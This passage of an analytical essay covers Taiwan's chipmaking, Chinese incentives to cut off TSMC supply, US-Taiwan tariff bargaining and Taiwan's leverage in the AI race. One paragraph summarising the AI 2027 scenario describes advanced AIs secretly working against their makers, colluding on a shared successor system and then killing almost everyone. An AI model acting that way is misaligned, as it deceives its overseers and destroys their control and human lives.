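War could also reduce Chinese production, which the table assumes to be safe. China's AI chips have relied on imported memory, and a blockade could keep out other supplies. According to the LessWrong post, the United States might bomb Chinese fabs, especially if TSMC's were already destroyed. China might in turn try to disable the American fabs, perhaps with cyberattacks. If both countries stopped making chips, the United States could still benefit from its larger existing stock.

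### When a cutoff would work

A cutoff would reduce compute slowly, leaving the world with about 63 percent of its expected compute after six months, by the earlier estimate. An attack on the chip supply would therefore probably come too late to prevent AGI if it were only a few months away. If AGI were ten years away, Arizona and other sites would have time to replace much of Taiwan's production before then. The denial motive should be strongest if Chinese leaders expect AGI in roughly one to four years.

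Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories can make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water. If so, the Arizona factories would give Beijing little reason to hurry. The deadline would instead be the arrival of AGI, and China would have to act well before then to affect the outcome.

Washington could also make up for part of the loss by concentrating American compute in one project. In AI 2027, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, the fictional leader. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, a 2.5-fold increase that equals a normal year of growth. The strongest American project could get through the first year of a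 cutoff with about as much compute as it would have had anyway, but every other American developer would have less.

### The Berlin comparison in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already linked Taiwan to the AGI race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, points to an "eerie convergence" between forecasts of AGI around 2027 and the date by which Taiwan watchers thought China might be ready to invade. He asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium deposits had been in Berlin in 1960, when the city was a Cold War flashpoint. He sees a real chance that the last stage of the AGI race will take place during a world war.

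The comparison shows why the location of the fabs is dangerous, but it fits the capture motive better than the denial motive. An army that took Berlin could have mined the uranium, but the fabs would probably no longer work if an army took Hsinchu.

The overlap in dates is also partly a coincidence. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, the Chinese Communist Party set a military modernisation goal for the armed forces' centenary in August 2027. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

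Aschenbrenner seems to consider the location of data centres more urgent than the location of fabs. He insists that American companies build their compute clusters in the United States and not in dictatorships that offer easy money, but he makes no similar demand about chipmaking. This priority is reasonable, because a government that controls a data centre might take the AI models inside it, while one that stops a fab only prevents the delivery of new chips. The Situational Awareness chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecasts that investment in chips, data centres and power will reach many trillions of dollars by the end of the decade.

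He also thought China could compete without Taiwan. He considered 7-nanometre chips, which SMIC can make, good enough for AI, and he expected the largest data centres to run short of electricity before chips. China builds power plants much faster than the United States and could steal American algorithms. If he was right, Beijing had less need to attack the fabs. But China has so far struggled to produce enough chips, as McGuire's estimate shows.

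Aschenbrenner expected a strong temptation to strike first once superintelligence was close, but he thought the targets would be the enemy's data centres. He hoped to avoid such a strike by having the United States build a clear lead and then offer China a deal, including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. If the target argument is right, this plan is dangerous because China might attack while the United States is still building its lead.

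### Why there is no war in *AI 2027*

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's compute in mid-2026, and some Communist Party members suggest blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralise the American chip advantage. China instead pools its chips in one enormous data centre and steals a leading American model in February 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

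In the scenario, by August AI is speeding up American AI research 25-fold and Chinese research only 10-fold. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Others would rather try to steal another model. China also wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest. The scenario does not explain why the hawks do not prevail.

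The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. The most advanced AIs on both sides are secretly working against their makers. In 2029 they arrange a peace deal that replaces them with a single shared system, and in 2030 this system kills almost everyone.

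In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer and loses its lead, though it keeps five times as much compute as its Chinese rival. In December 2027 China fears that the United States will gain a permanent lead, and it considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. It was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement but settle on none. In July 2028 the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty that both governments accept, and chip fabs begin to make processors that can run only approved AI systems.

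In both endings, AIs reach a deal before either government starts a war, and China's economic dependence on Taiwan plays almost no part in that outcome. The speed of events may also explain the restraint, because a cutoff in late 2027 would have had only a few months to take effect before superintelligence arrived. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence that war is unlikely. According to the scenario's takeaways, a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, and the two endings explore only some of these possibilities.

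### A war that is not about AI

War might also come for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasters for treating a conflict over Taiwan as a result of the AI race or leaving it out. China is building barges for landing troops, and its exercises around the island could quickly turn into a blockade. Xi was 72 when the post appeared and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime and before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China.

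Such a war would slow AI development even if Beijing didn't intend it to. Leaders might also start to take AGI seriously during the fighting and deliberately attack fabs and data centres. The post also raises the possibility that a blockade could gain China better access to Taiwan's chips without an invasion. To end the crisis, Washington might loosen its export controls or let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. China would then get something like what it would want from capturing the fabs, while the fabs stayed intact.

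The argument relied on longer AI timelines. When the post appeared, around the start of 2026, some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s, which left many years in which an unrelated war could come first. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

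Official US assessments do not predict an invasion that soon. The Pentagon wrote in December 2025 that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but in March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

The LessWrong post gives higher odds from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money. Around the start of 2026, its users put the chance of an invasion at 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The post calls the first figure a little high. Both figures exclude blockades, so they may understate the risk to the chip supply. They also imply a fairly steady risk of 10 to 12 percent a year, with no jump in the years when AGI might arrive.

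At 10 percent a year, the chance of an invasion would be about 11 percent by the end of 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2035. If the shorter AI timelines are right, AGI will probably arrive before a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. If AGI takes another decade, such a war is more likely to come first, although a play-money market is a weak basis for a forecast that far ahead.

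## Whether Taiwan is a player or a prize

Taiwan is a player if its own decisions change what others do, and a prize if others fight or bargain over it. A prize can matter enormously and still decide nothing, as an oilfield does for the countries that depend on it. Taiwan could also be both, with real choices about its chips but no part in the discussions between the United States and China about the island's future.

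Four abilities would make Taiwan a player in the AI race: withholding chips, bargaining over where fabs are built, setting rules for who may buy the chips, and building its own frontier AI. The useful evidence for each is a case where a government or company changed its plans because of a decision made in Taiwan. Either the government in Taipei or TSMC may make that decision, and they do not always want the same thing.

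### What Taiwan's leaders say

Tsai Ing-wen, president from 2016 to 2024, used the term "silicon shield" in a 2021 article for Foreign Affairs. She wrote that the shield lets Taiwan "protect itself and others" from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains, in a sentence that does not mention invasion (Presidential Office, *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy*, 2021). By late 2022, when many Americans saw their dependence on Taiwan as a danger, Tsai insisted that it was "not a risk", according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times.

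Her successor, Lai Ching-te, presents Taiwan as a reliable supplier. The Taipei Times reported that he opened Computex, a technology trade show in Taipei, on 2 June 2026 by saying that keeping the political status quo was Taiwan's most responsible pledge to the global supply chain. The pledge has value because Taiwan could break it by declaring independence, which could change China's behaviour more than any decision about chips.

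At the SEMICON Taiwan chip show that September, Lai told guests from 38 countries that chips had given Taiwan industrial ties around the world, and he praised TSMC's investments in Arizona, Japan and Germany, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, told the same audience by video that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability".

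Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in Foreign Affairs on 3 November 2026 that the United States is competing with China for dominance in superintelligence, his word for AI, and that Taiwan is its "indispensable" partner. According to Voice of America's (2026) summary, Lin divides the industry into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and argues that the United States needs an advantage in all five and Taiwan's help to get it. He was also answering President Trump, who has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. The State Department replied that it valued its ties with Taiwan and welcomed TSMC's additional $100 billion investment in Arizona, which will make the United States somewhat less dependent on Taiwan.

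Lin's word "partner" is more tactful than "shield". In the Taipei Times' *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025), Oeuillet warns that talk of a shield makes the Taiwanese seem to be holding the world hostage. But Lin's wording also carries a risk, because the more convincing his claim that America cannot win without Taiwan, the more reason China has to stop the supply.

### What TSMC and the opposition say

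TSMC's executives have played down the political power of chips. Mark Liu, then chairman, told the New York Times in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause a Chinese invasion nor prevent one, and that peace depended on Washington and Beijing. His successor, C.C. Wei, appeared beside President Lai in March 2025 and attributed the company's new American investment to customer demand. TSMC gave much the same explanation after the trade agreement of January 2026.

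TSMC calls its decisions commercial partly out of diplomacy, since it is under political pressure. But it does answer to different people from the government. The state's National Development Fund owns only about 6 percent of its shares, and foreign investors own most of the rest. The government wants the best technology to stay on the island, while TSMC also has to satisfy American customers and avoid American tariffs. Other Taiwanese companies are franker about the pressure. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026), Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, says of expanding abroad, "I don't think we have a choice".

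The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), accuses the government of giving too much away. Former president Ma Ying-jeou described TSMC's 2025 investment as selling the company to Trump for protection, and other KMT politicians warned that the January 2026 agreement would hollow out the island's industry. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Chris Miller, the American historian who wrote *Chip War*, dismissed the hollowing-out charge at a Taipei forum, saying that anyone who believed it had not visited Hsinchu or Tainan in a long time. TSMC's building plans support him for now, because most of its new advanced fabs will be in Taiwan. The KMT has a stronger case that the government got little protection in return.

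### Withholding chips

Taiwan has openly used chips as a diplomatic weapon once. South Africa, which does not recognise Taiwan, had been pressing it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital, and had downgraded the office's status. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including chips and memory, would need prior approval. South Africa asked for talks, and two days later Taiwan suspended the curbs.

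This was a small success by the standard of changing what others do, because South Africa returned to talks. But it is poor evidence of wider power, since South Africa buys few advanced chips and could get most ordinary ones elsewhere, and Taiwan dropped the measure before anyone could see whether it hurt. South Africa also supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers use, so a longer dispute might have harmed both sides.

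Taiwan could not easily do the same to the United States. North American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and the United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier. The customers also own the chip designs, so TSMC could refuse to make Nvidia's chips but could not lawfully sell them to someone else. Washington can also block TSMC's sales through export controls. In 2020 it used them to make TSMC stop supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

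Taiwan followed the United States when it added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, among 601 new entries. Washington had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build fabs for a Chinese network linked to Huawei. American rules had not stopped that work, so Taiwan's listing still closed a gap.

TSMC has more practical power over chip supply than Taiwan's government, because it decides how much capacity to build and how to divide it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a $7 trillion expansion with 36 new chip plants, and that TSMC's executives found the idea absurd. OpenAI disputed the $7 trillion figure. TSMC has since expanded quickly but still cannot meet demand, and its caution has probably slowed the growth of compute more than any Taiwanese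 law has. The company is therefore a player in the AI race, but it has used its power to avoid losing money on empty plants rather than to win anything for Taiwan.

### Bargaining over where the chips are made

In late September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted half of the chips America needs to be made in the United States. "It's vital for you to have us produce 50%," he recalled telling the Taiwanese, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). He argued that the United States would be better able to defend Taiwan if it depended on the island less, which is the opposite of the silicon shield argument. Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) adds that he linked the split to "some kind of security guarantee".

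Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief tariff negotiator, returned from Washington on 1 October and said the latest talks had not covered the idea. She added that "we will not agree to such a condition", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025).

The two sides signed a broader agreement in January 2026. In return for the promised $250 billion of investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, down from 20. The agreement also limits any future chip tariffs under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a Taiwanese company building fabs in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the fabs' planned capacity without paying these tariffs during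 construction, and 1.5 times their capacity once the fabs are finished.

The second quota comes close to Lutnick's demand. A company that finishes American fabs able to make 100,000 wafers a month may import the equivalent of another 150,000 duty-free. If it supplied the American market only in these two ways, its local fabs would provide 40 percent of the wafers, which matches the Trump administration's target. Taipei had refused 50 percent, but it signed terms that reward companies for reaching 40 percent. Companies do not have to reach that share, however, because they can import more at a reduced tariff.

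Comparison with Japan and South Korea gives mixed evidence of Taiwan's bargaining power. For a 15 percent tariff, Japan promised $550 billion, about 13 percent of its annual output, and South Korea promised $350 billion, about 19 percent. Taiwan's $250 billion is about 25 percent of its output, even without the credit guarantees. By this measure, Taiwan's chips did not reduce the amount it had to promise. But Lutnick said the sum included $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025, and Taiwan kept more control over the money. Washington has much of the say over the projects that Japan and South Korea finance, whereas Taiwanese companies follow their own plans, an arrangement that Taiwan's cabinet calls the "Taiwan model", the Taipei Times reported.

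The Commerce Department's terms include no security guarantee for Taiwan. Months earlier, an opinion piece in the Taipei Times had complained that Washington was asking for billions without offering one.

Even the tariff terms kept changing. In February 2026 the two sides signed a follow-on trade agreement, which needs approval from Taiwan's legislature, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs later that month, and that in early March Taiwan was still waiting for Washington to tell it where the agreement stood. In July the United States imposed a 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese goods under a different law. The final rate depended on an investigation into alleged excess capacity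 in Taiwan's factories, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

The larger threat was still the chip tariffs. The agreement that was supposed to settle the matter had left Washington free to ask for more. Cheng Li-chiun said in June that Taiwan wanted its exemptions settled before these tariffs began, and that until then "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In September Lutnick repeated that companies that do not build in the United States should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He also expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion of investment, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

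Taiwan has held firmer on its newest technology. The government must approve large investments abroad, and it has long required TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. In late 2025 officials said they would require two. How much the change matters depends on whether officials count processes still in development. TSMC does its research in Taiwan and starts each new process near its engineers, so the rule has so far mostly required a gap that would exist anyway. The rule would test Taiwan's power if Washington demanded the newest process and TSMC was willing to provide it.

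### Setting the rules for who gets them

Taiwan mostly enforces rules that the United States writes. In June 2026 it was considering new limits on AI chip sales to China, and The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) describes the aim as aligning with the United States. Taiwan had not treated unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Its leaders had been uneasy about restricting an industry that had given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market.

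Washington can also loosen the rules without Taiwan's consent. Trump did not need Taipei's permission to let Nvidia sell H200 processors to China, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Taiwan could have blocked their export to China, but that would have meant a quarrel with both Nvidia and the White House.

Enforcement still gives Taiwan some influence. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei through intermediaries show how much compute can reach China when checks on customers fail. Criminal penalties and closer inspection in Taiwan could make American controls much more effective, even though Taiwan does not choose their targets.

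Taiwan's position is similarly awkward in Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for chips and AI among trusted countries. By November 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The State Department lists Taiwan, which makes the chips at the centre of the project, as a "Non-Signatory Participant". Taiwan instead supports the declaration through a joint statement it signed with the United States in January 2026. The reason is probably diplomatic, since most members do not recognise Taiwan and would rather not sign beside it. Taiwan can still take part in the practical work, but it has less standing to shape the group's rules than countries that make far fewer advanced chips.

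### Taiwan's own AI

Taiwan does not build frontier models. The government's TAIDE project adapts open models from Meta and Google for Taiwanese users, partly so they don't have to rely on Chinese models. Foxconn based its FoxBrain model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it in about four weeks on 120 Nvidia H100 processors. Meta used more than 16,000 of the same processors to train the largest version of Llama 3.1.

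In 2025 Nvidia, Foxconn and Taiwan's government announced a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, but the American company xAI already had about 200,000 processors at one site that year. Electricity also limits how much computing power Taiwan can add. The state power company stopped approving large data centres in northern Taiwan in 2024, and AI data centres have to compete with the fabs for power.

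In *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, Lin (2026) proposes an alliance that combines "Taiwan’s chips, America’s models, Japan’s robotics, and Europe’s industrial applications". He does not seem to expect a Taiwanese rival to OpenAI. This division of labour is sensible for an island short of electricity, and Taiwan could become a serious competitor in robots and drones. But it leaves American companies and their government to decide how to train and release the most powerful systems.

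### Taiwan in the Trump-Xi talks

The case for calling Taiwan a prize is strongest in diplomacy, where the United States and China bargain over it. Brookings (2026) describes their relationship as a long contest of "coercive bargaining over Taiwan’s status", in which neither wants a war to change the status quo.

Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Benard and Feith objected in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* that people often described Taiwan as one more negotiable item, when it was the centre of the technology on which American AI depends. According to Iannone (2026), in *Taiwan's 'AI shield' needs ASEAN*, Trump came home musing that arms sales to Taiwan made a useful negotiating chip. The secretary of state insisted that nothing had changed, but a weapons package worth billions of dollars remained frozen. Bargaining over arms is also hard to reconcile with President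 Reagan's 1982 assurances to Taiwan, one of which was that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales.

Iannone concludes that "chips buy attention, not agency". The summit partly supports this. Taiwan's role in AI did not stop Trump from treating its defence as negotiable. Yet there is no sign that he traded it away, and American dependence on TSMC may be one reason. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also warns that Washington can use the chip industry as leverage against Taiwan through tariffs and costly concessions. The trade talks have largely confirmed this.

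In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Hsiao suggests that Washington use the same dependence in Taiwan's favour by telling Beijing that American AI needs a stable Taiwan. This might help, but Taiwan would be relying on an American president to make its case. Lai made the case himself on 20 May, days after the summit, saying in the Presidential Office's *President Lai delivers address on second anniversary of taking office* (2026) that forces outside Taiwan's borders cannot decide its future.

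Taiwan controls some of what would make that true, chiefly its defence. Lai had proposed about $40 billion in special military spending, but the legislature, where the KMT and its allies hold a majority, did not pass the plan in full. He said the failure would seriously affect peace in the strait. At the Taipei forum, David Feith, a former White House official, said Washington also saw Taiwan's defence spending as too low for its wealth and the danger it faces.

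The KMT would take a different approach to Beijing. Its chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, promised before a visit to the United States in June that "we would not be troublemakers", and argued that Taiwan's constitution is a "one China" constitution that could steady relations with Beijing. Taiwan's voters will choose between these approaches in the presidential election of January 2028, and their choice could change China's willingness to wait.
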